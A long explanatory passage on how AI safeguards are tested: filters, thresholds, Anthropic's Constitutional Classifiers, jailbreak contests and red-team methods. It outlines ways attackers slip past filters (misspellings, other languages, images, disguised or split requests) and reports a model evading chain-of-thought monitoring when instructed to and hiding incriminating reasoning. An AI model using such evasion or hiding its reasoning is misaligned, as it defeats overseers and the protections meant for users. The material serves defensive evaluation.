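A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, so it usually turns a common word like "library" into one token but may split a rare word, a name or a misspelling into several. A person reads the correct and misspelt versions as the same word, but the model receives different numbers for each and has to learn in training that they mean the same thing. Large models are good at this, but a small filter may not be, and it may use a different tokeniser from the model it protects. Developers can convert text to a standard form before filtering it, and can train the filter on varied spellings.

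Languages and images can also expose mismatched generalisation. For example, a model may understand Welsh well but have seen only a handful of refusals in it during training. Models that accept images convert them into numbers that are processed alongside the text tokens, so a picture of a page can convey the same words as typed text. A filter that reads only text will miss those words. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard* that changing the form of a request can also help it get past filters outside the model. They recommend independent checks on the input, the reasoning and the output. Checking the output can help because the answer may be in plain text even when the request wasn't. OpenAI tests its models on harmful requests that combine text and images, and found GPT-6 Astra generally safer on these than its predecessor.

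Passing a test in English text doesn't show that a safeguard works in other languages or media. Testing other languages takes people who know them well enough to recognise a harmful answer and to tell a real refusal from a confused reply.

### Reasoning and chance

A chain of thought lets a model work out which instruction should prevail. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B followed stated priorities 73% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it, but the smallest Qwen 3 model only improved from 51% to 53%. Reasoning seems to help when a model can already apply the rule.

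The reasoning can itself contain harmful material. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss warns that the chain of thought has not been trained to the same safety standards as the final answer, and advises developers not to show it to users. A tester therefore has to record whether a failure occurred in the answer or only in the reasoning, and whether the product shows the reasoning to users. The guide also tells developers to delete the reasoning once the model has answered, except around tool calls. If the model declined a request, its context on the next turn therefore includes the refusal but not the reasoning behind it.

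Monitoring the chain of thought is also becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. OpenAI continues to monitor reasoning, but says developers also need methods that don't rely on it alone.

Chance affects every model, whether or not it reasons. The model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

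pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature setting. For simplicity, suppose the library's chatbot has only two ways to start its reply to the football question, and at T = 1 it declines with a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 99², or 9,801 to 1. At T = 2 they shrink to √99, or about 10 to 1, so the chatbot would talk about football roughly one time in eleven, even though neither the model nor the question has changed. A provider can restrict the range of temperatures, and a filter can check each reply however it was generated.

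Averages hide much of this variation. McCauley and colleagues ran every scenario five times, and even the least consistent model's overall score had a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points. But Kimi K2.5's score on rules about disclosing information varied by 7.4 points.

Even a low success rate per attempt adds up over many attempts. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after its training in the hierarchy. Before the training, 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but people made about 33 attempts per task and eventually broke 36.2% of the tasks. After it, 0.4% of attempts succeeded and people broke 11.7% of the tasks, even though they made more attempts, about 52 per task. People revised their approach as they went, so the per-task rates reflect learning as well as luck.

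### The same model in an app and through an API

An API, or application programming interface, lets a developer's software send requests to a model directly. The developer usually writes the system prompt and chooses settings such as the amount of reasoning. In its own chat app, a company makes those choices and may add filters, search and memory. The library's chatbot and the company's app can therefore refuse different requests even if they run the same model.

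A model's responses can also depend on the user's account. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for users it believes are under 18. A tester with a new account and one with a flagged account may therefore accurately report different behavior from the same model.

Published results often describe a model without the product around it. Conley and Chang tested models through APIs and warn that their results don't describe finished products with system prompts and filters. OpenAI likewise runs its main jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it uses in production. Such tests show the developer how well one layer works, but they probably overstate how easily an ordinary user could get harmful help. A test of the finished app, however, can hide a weak layer, as in SecureBio's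 tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers record the model version, system prompt, settings, type of account and date so that others can reproduce a finding.

### What documentation can teach

Testers can learn from documentation which roles exist, how they rank, what a setting controls, and when the software discards old reasoning. Open-weight models are the easiest to study in this way because anyone can read the exact format and run the tokeniser. Companies publish less about their own apps, so a tester may not know the full system prompt, the filters or the method of summarising.

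Documentation mostly describes intended behaviour. OpenAI's API reference defines developer messages as instructions the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". In tests where the two conflicted, GPT-5-Mini followed the developer message 83% of the time before the extra training and 95% after it. No manual gives that figure for the library's own prompt, catalogue and readers, so someone has to measure it, and do so again when the model changes.

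Testers learn other things only through practice. Someone who has read thousands of replies can often tell whether a model misunderstood a request, refused it or gave a deliberately vague answer, and knows roughly how much a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. Some of this experience goes out of date quickly. In Cisco's tests, a person used to Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched on would have badly misjudged the same model with it switched off.

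## How filters fail

A filter fails when it blocks a harmless request (a false positive) or lets a harmful one through (a missed detection). Moving its threshold makes one error rarer but the other more common.

### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. A blunt request for a nerve agent recipe scores 0.98 and a question about football scores 0.01, so almost any threshold separates them. But a worried parent's question about a toxic cleaning product scores 0.6, and a poisoner's carefully worded question scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.55, the filter blocks the parent's question and lets the poisoner's through. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 stops the poisoner, but the filter still blocks the parent, along with more harmless questions. Raising it to 0.65 helps the parent but lets more harmful requests through. No threshold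 handles both people correctly, because the parent's question scores higher than the poisoner's.

Harmful requests are also rare, so a low false-positive rate can still mean many false positives. Say that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests, misses 5 and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. In general, if h is the share of all requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, then:

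share of blocked requests that are harmful = ch / (ch + f(1 − h))

In this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01% for half of the blocked requests to be harmful. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a company that suspended everyone its filter blocked would mostly suspend innocent people.

If the developer lowers the threshold, the filter might catch 99% of harmful requests and block 2% of harmless ones. That would stop 4 more harmful requests and block about 15,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,750 harmless requests for each extra harmful one stopped. Few companies would accept that to prevent rude jokes, but some might accept it to prevent help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

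Developers may decide how many false positives they can tolerate and then look for the best detection within that limit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) did this at Anthropic for a pair of filters against chemical weapons. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false positives. For example, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on a collection of real multi-turn conversations, and at most 5 points on harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous.

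### The safety margin and dual-use subjects

Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced Claude Fable 5's return after a temporary withdrawal, calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

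The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak may only get the model to do something in the margin, such as routine defensive work that the filter would usually block. A more serious one gets the model to do something harmful, and a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor, though it had drawn the boundaries itself. The extra caution also makes it harder for users to get help with routine security work. After one reported bypass, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so these users may still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

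Once Fable 5 was available again, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains the filters to distinguish.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
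| Benign use | Installing security updates | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, are hard to filter because the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A penetration tester and a thief may both ask for a way into the same server, but only the tester has the owner's permission. But few people have a good reason to ask how to turn a pathogen into a weapon, so a developer can block that narrow subject without inconveniencing many users.

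The boundary in cybersecurity also moves. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but to let it find the ones those models can, because defenders need to fix them. When a competitor releases a better model, some vulnerabilities should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, even though neither Fable 5 nor the request has changed.

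Biology requests are as difficult to filter as cybersecurity requests. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic later rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. It is better at separating everyday questions from research, so people can now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result, but it still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

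### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, named after the list of rules, or constitution, that says what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model without safety training writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Other software translates and paraphrases them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains the filters on the results and a large stock of harmless text. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

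The 2025 system had one filter for requests and another for answers. The second filter estimated after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single one that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of those invited, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in a general product.

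The researchers then trained smaller filters with better data and less cautious thresholds. In automated tests, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant.

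People soon broke the improved system. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. A real attacker would usually have to test an answer by following it, and might face a repaired filter the next day.

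The earlier contest also exposed a programming error that let the software send up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the output filter had signalled it to stop. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the filter had detected the harmful text. A red team therefore has to test the finished product as well as the filter's scores.

### Gaps in coverage, context and understanding

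A filter covers only the subjects its developer has chosen. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* notes that Constitutional Classifiers "focus narrowly on specific harms", in that case weapons. The cybersecurity filters on Fable 5 are not meant to catch scams that involve no malware or other hacking. Anthropic has separate filters for some neighbouring subjects and considers others harmless. A narrow scope reduces false positives, but it also means that a tester who finds that a model helps with fraud may have found a subject that no filter covers rather than a filter that failed.

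A filter can also fail because it checks only part of an exchange. The 2025 system scored requests and answers separately, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this, because an answer may look harmless alone but be plainly dangerous when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which first checks the request and then checks the answer alongside it as the model writes. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new filter took 50% more compute to run.

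Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a model's accuracy drops when an attacker disguises a request or an answer. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% with one disguise and 49% with another. The gap between the two disguises worried them because it suggests an attacker might find another that lowers accuracy even less.

A filter may also miss a meaning that the model it guards would detect, because developers usually build filters from smaller models to limit the cost of checking every request. When Sharma and colleagues trained filters of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate. Using a filter as large as the main model would help, but would make each answer much more expensive.

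Cunningham and colleagues got around much of this cost by using the model's own internal calculations. As a model processes each token, it produces thousands of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many. Their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 blocked nearly as many jailbreaks as a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless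 scientific questions.

Scoring an answer as it appears also makes false alarms more likely. In an answer of a thousand tokens, the filter can exceed the threshold by mistake at any token, and one such mistake stops the whole reply. The researchers therefore trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would seldom trigger a block. They also gave more weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, because dangerous answers often start harmlessly and the probe should not learn to flag those harmless openings.

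### Layers that share a blind spot

If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they let through 0.1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they all miss the same requests.

A small overlap is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests fool every layer, and that the layers' other errors are independent. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 9.1% of the remaining requests. The total that gets through is:

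0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, 0.1% of those requests get past all three. If the filters share a blind spot covering 1% of harmful requests and their other errors are independent, about 1.1% get through, roughly eleven times as many. A fourth filter with the same blind spot would only reduce that to 1.0%. The real rate may be higher because attackers don't choose their requests at random, and someone who finds wording that falls in the blind spot can reuse it.

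Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from the 2025 contest. The safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers to 14% of them, which fell to 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the other layers. These figures don't show how much the two filters' errors overlapped, because they don't include how many attacks the output filter missed by itself.

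Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly, by testing how closely pairs of filters agreed on which of about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming looked most harmful. The probe agreed less with a separate filter than two separate filters agreed with each other, even though all three had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe's score with the separate filter's also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the scores of the two separate filters. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to judge it, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the separate filter. Adding a filter that uses different information may therefore help more than adding a stronger version of the existing one.

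### The 2026 system

In the final design, the probe checks every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a larger filter checks the exchange too, and the system blocks it if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. Many false positives from the probe are acceptable because most only use a little computing time and the user never notices. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger filter, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, which would mean 500 refusals per million requests.

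In this arrangement, the larger filter reads only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't catch what the probe misses, as it could in defence in depth, where either layer can block a request. If the probe flags 99% of harmful exchanges and the larger filter then helps to stop 95% of those, the system stops about 94%, less than either figure. The probe's threshold for flagging therefore has to be low.

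Cunningham and colleagues counted the "high-risk" vulnerabilities in each version of the system. An attack was high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to separate filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
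| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new filters add about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filters. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from different filters and different samples of traffic. In the researchers' comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

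The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The rates were 1 in 198,000 for the final system and 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters, but if the two were equally easy to break, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. It is safer to conclude that Anthropic made the filters need far less computation without any visible loss of strength.

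Participants in a contest may find no universal jailbreak even when one exists. In one contest, they found none that got fully detailed answers from a system with a small filter followed by a larger one. Experts working outside the contest later found universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools.

### Waiting for better filters

By November 2026, Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", because it had found that these filters did not yet meet the standard it thinks more capable models require. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei argues in the essay that whether someone can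 misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. A passage from the essay in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, attributes that delay mainly to work on alignment and on protecting the model's parameters from theft. When Anthropic lacked a precise biology filter for Fable 5, it released the model with nearly the whole subject blocked, because waiting for one would have taken weeks or months. In November it held back general release instead.

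## How a red-team exercise is run

The people who run a red-team exercise make many of the important decisions before anyone attacks the model. In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out a wider process for evaluating safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, lists the safeguards it plans to use, uses red teaming and other methods to gather evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

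### The attacker and the goal

An exercise needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. A safeguard that stops a novice with one account and a weekend to spend may not stop a funded group that includes a biologist. UK AISI suggests turning the developer's rules for users into requirements for its safeguards. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also state which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. Testers can then try to show that the safeguards don't meet the requirement.

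The threat model also helps determine whom to recruit. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting each area of testing with a question about what could go wrong, for whom, and who or what would cause it. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. Misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

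Testers with a vague goal and little time tend to go for whatever breaks easily. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found that crowdsourced teams typically concentrated on harms that were quick to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. But testers with a narrow goal can miss problems that nobody predicted. Testers of GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI therefore gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and may set specific subjects and threat models for more structured tests.

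### What counts as a failure

Two people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model failed, so a team needs scoring rules before it starts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the rules at Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI labs, businesses and public bodies. Graders first score the user's request without seeing the reply, because a request looks more malicious after a dangerous reply and less so after a harmless one. They then score how much the reply helped by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets working code, for example, only has to find a target, but one who gets an explanation of the attack also has to write the code.

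The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. Scale counts writing a working scanner as a medium failure if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical failure if the user named a target. Graders judge the conversation as a whole, so a model that supplies a tool in three harmless-looking pieces is treated as having supplied the whole tool. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

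In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse. An open-weight model did worst, violating the rules on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. A language model marked a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on, so the percentages don't show how severe the violations were.

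The gap between 44% and 1% is far too large to be chance, but a different judge or set of prompts could change its size. Scale chose both, and it has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing. Each test used a single message, although Oathout and colleagues advise testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, since attackers use them that way. The violation rate doesn't count needless refusals, so it can't show which model is most useful to defenders.

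### The level of access

The organisers next decide which version of the model the testers will attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | It is harder to use and may not show everything the model can do |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether refusal training works, and what later training has added | It differs from the product the public will use |
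| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | How some of the filters and other layers perform | It may lack account enforcement and other responses to misuse |
| After release | How the complete product performs | Users already have access to it |

A team that tests only the finished product may miss a weak layer like the one SecureBio found. The finished product still needs a test, because the developer may have already fixed problems found in an early version. Attackers also face the whole system, so Microsoft's red team, which has worked on more than 100 generative AI products, tries to imitate real attacks on complete systems.

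The interface affects the results too. With an API, testers can write programs that send many requests, while the ordinary app shows them what a typical user would see. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several replies to the same prompt side by side, which makes intermittent failures easier to spot.

### What the model can do without safeguards

When a protected model gives a useless answer to a dangerous question, either the safeguards worked or the model didn't know the answer. Testers can tell which by putting the same question to a "helpful-only" version, which has the same abilities but will answer requests that the public version refuses. If they skip this comparison, they may mistake the model's ignorance for effective safeguards, and the protection from that ignorance will disappear when a later model knows more.

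An unprotected version also helps testers develop attacks and judge the results. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers received a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. They could start with an attack on the unprotected model and refine it as Anthropic added layers of protection. They could also score harmful answers more precisely, since the unprotected model showed how good an answer could be.

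Even these measurements may be too low. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release.

### Testing, grading and reporting

How much time testers have can determine which weaknesses they find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two companies described six or seven months of testing before release. A safeguard that withstands half an hour of attack may fail within a month, so a result means little unless readers know how long the testing lasted.

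Graders then apply the agreed rules to the replies. Grading errors can make a safeguard look stronger or weaker than it is. A team that skips grading has only transcripts and the testers' impressions.

OpenAI asks its testers to record the full prompt and reply or the whole conversation, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. Engineers may need the full exchange to reproduce the failure, and the reasons to understand why an odd but harmless-looking reply worried a specialist. The company must then decide whether the reply broke an existing policy. If no policy covers it, the company may write a new one or change how it wants the model to behave.

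### Repairs and retests

A repair can fail, or can block only the exact wording a tester reported, so developers need to repeat the original attack and try variations on it. Otherwise an old jailbreak may still work on the next model, as one did on DeepSeek's.

OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests that it can rerun easily. For DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in the safeguards against misinformation, sexual images and images of self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts based on theirs. A classifier checked whether the system either refused each forbidden request or rewrote it acceptably before passing it to the image generator. UK AISI recommends reassessing safeguards regularly because one that is strong enough at release may not withstand later jailbreaks.

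OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. A team with expertise in both red teaming and biosecurity looked for universal jailbreaks. The team had access to prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the chains of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI could also switch off individual safeguards so the team could test the others separately. The two sides met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing.

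The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the configuration, repaired parts of its policy enforcement and trained some classifiers further. The institute had also found universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI used to improve its monitoring and measure the improvement.

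OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers so that they would not keep losing access. This made the search more efficient, but it also let them find weaknesses an ordinary attacker would probably never reach. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the full system became substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing one. That conclusion assumes that the bans work and that an attacker cannot keep opening new accounts.

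Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, similar access to several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Both received details of the safeguards' design, a list of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic reports that government testers found some filters vulnerable to prompt injection and others that missed disguised harmful content, but it doesn't say which institute found what. Anthropic fixed the prompt injection weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised text. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, because blocking that jailbreak alone would have left similar ones available.

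These accounts come mostly from the companies that the institute tested. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, reports that the biosecurity work with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

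### How instructions change the findings

Two teams that follow these steps on the same model can still find different weaknesses if their instructions differ. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then measured the effect of instructions in an experiment with AI models as the attackers.

In one study, researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had used with human testers. A language model rewrote each set to ask for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, and another model judged whether each had succeeded.

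| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The differences are larger for individual models and types of harm than in the averages. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but about 5% of the time when they named a more specific physical harm, apparently because the model detected the danger and refused. A team with only the specific instructions would therefore have judged GLM-5.2 much safer than a team with the general ones would have. For psychological harm, by contrast, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate across the five models.

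Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much these choices matter compared with the choice of model. A typical change in the kind of harm requested multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. A company could therefore appear to have made its model safer when it had only changed the kind of harm it asked testers to look for.

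The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about the kind of harm. The researchers assigned the harms and levels of detail themselves, but whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions depended on how it was originally written. With only five original sets, some other difference between them could explain the results. Human testers may also respond differently from AI attackers. For instance, a definition of harm may make an AI attacker more cautious but not a person. Graders still need a definition, even if the testers never see it.

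### How researchers choose their tests

People's training also affects what they look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming, all with a background in computer science. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts for ones that work, and the other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen studied only single messages, so they would miss failures that develop over a conversation.

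None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computing on red teaming, although some had done so on other projects. One said that judging whether instructions for making a poison gas are accurate takes a professional. Another observed that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", since a model may agree to a dangerous request and then give made-up instructions. Without a specialist, a team may count made-up instructions as a serious failure or overlook instructions that would work.

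Ten of the interviewees reused existing collections, which meant adopting other people's decisions about what counts as harm. One found that a popular collection of more than 100 harmful actions largely repeated the same actions in different words. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from a different collection because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. A model's score on a reused collection can therefore depend on judgements that the person reporting it did not make.

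Alvarado Garcia and colleagues spoke mainly to academics. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The study also excluded work on security exploits and code, so its findings may not apply to red teams at large AI companies. The joint exercises with UK AISI, for example, did bring in biosecurity experts. But companies and researchers often use public collections, so the gaps can spread well beyond the collections' creators.

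### Is red teaming for show?

In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a solution to every AI risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. The six exercises they reviewed included tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Testers found problematic behaviour in every exercise, but none led to a model being withheld. Only three exercises had public examples of what the testers found, and none had a public figure for its full cost. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the problems.

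Releasing a model after red teaming doesn't prove that the exercise was for show, since the company may have fixed the faults first. The review also relied on public information, and companies may do more in private. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. At least one company, Anthropic, has since held models back, pausing releases in November 2026.

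Much of the objection is about vagueness, and Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to address it. Before an exercise, the organisers should say which version of the model they will test, which threat they have in mind and how much risk they would accept. They should then record who took part and whether the testers' time, computing power and access resembled those of a real attacker. Afterwards, they should say who will see the report, who must fix the problems and how anyone will check the fixes. These answers let others examine a company's claim that it "red-teamed" a model, which could otherwise mean almost anything.

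Better reporting doesn't give testers power over a release, however. An internal team may hesitate to recommend stopping a launch because its employer wants to go ahead, and an outside team can recommend stopping it but usually can't enforce the recommendation. In OpenAI's own paper, Ahmad and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers.

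UK AISI's process ends with a written justification of why the safeguards are sufficient, which the developer should share with outside reviewers. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which the institute published in May 2025, gives an example of how test results can support a decision that safeguards are sufficient. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that reviewers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. A reader might therefore be unable to tell which of two companies had the stronger safeguards, even if both reported their exercises in full.

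## Automated search and human skill compared

Red teams no longer have to write every attack by hand. Language models could already write attacks in 2022, and newer tools also combine, test and revise them. How much a skilled person still adds depends on the kind of automation.

### Four kinds of testing

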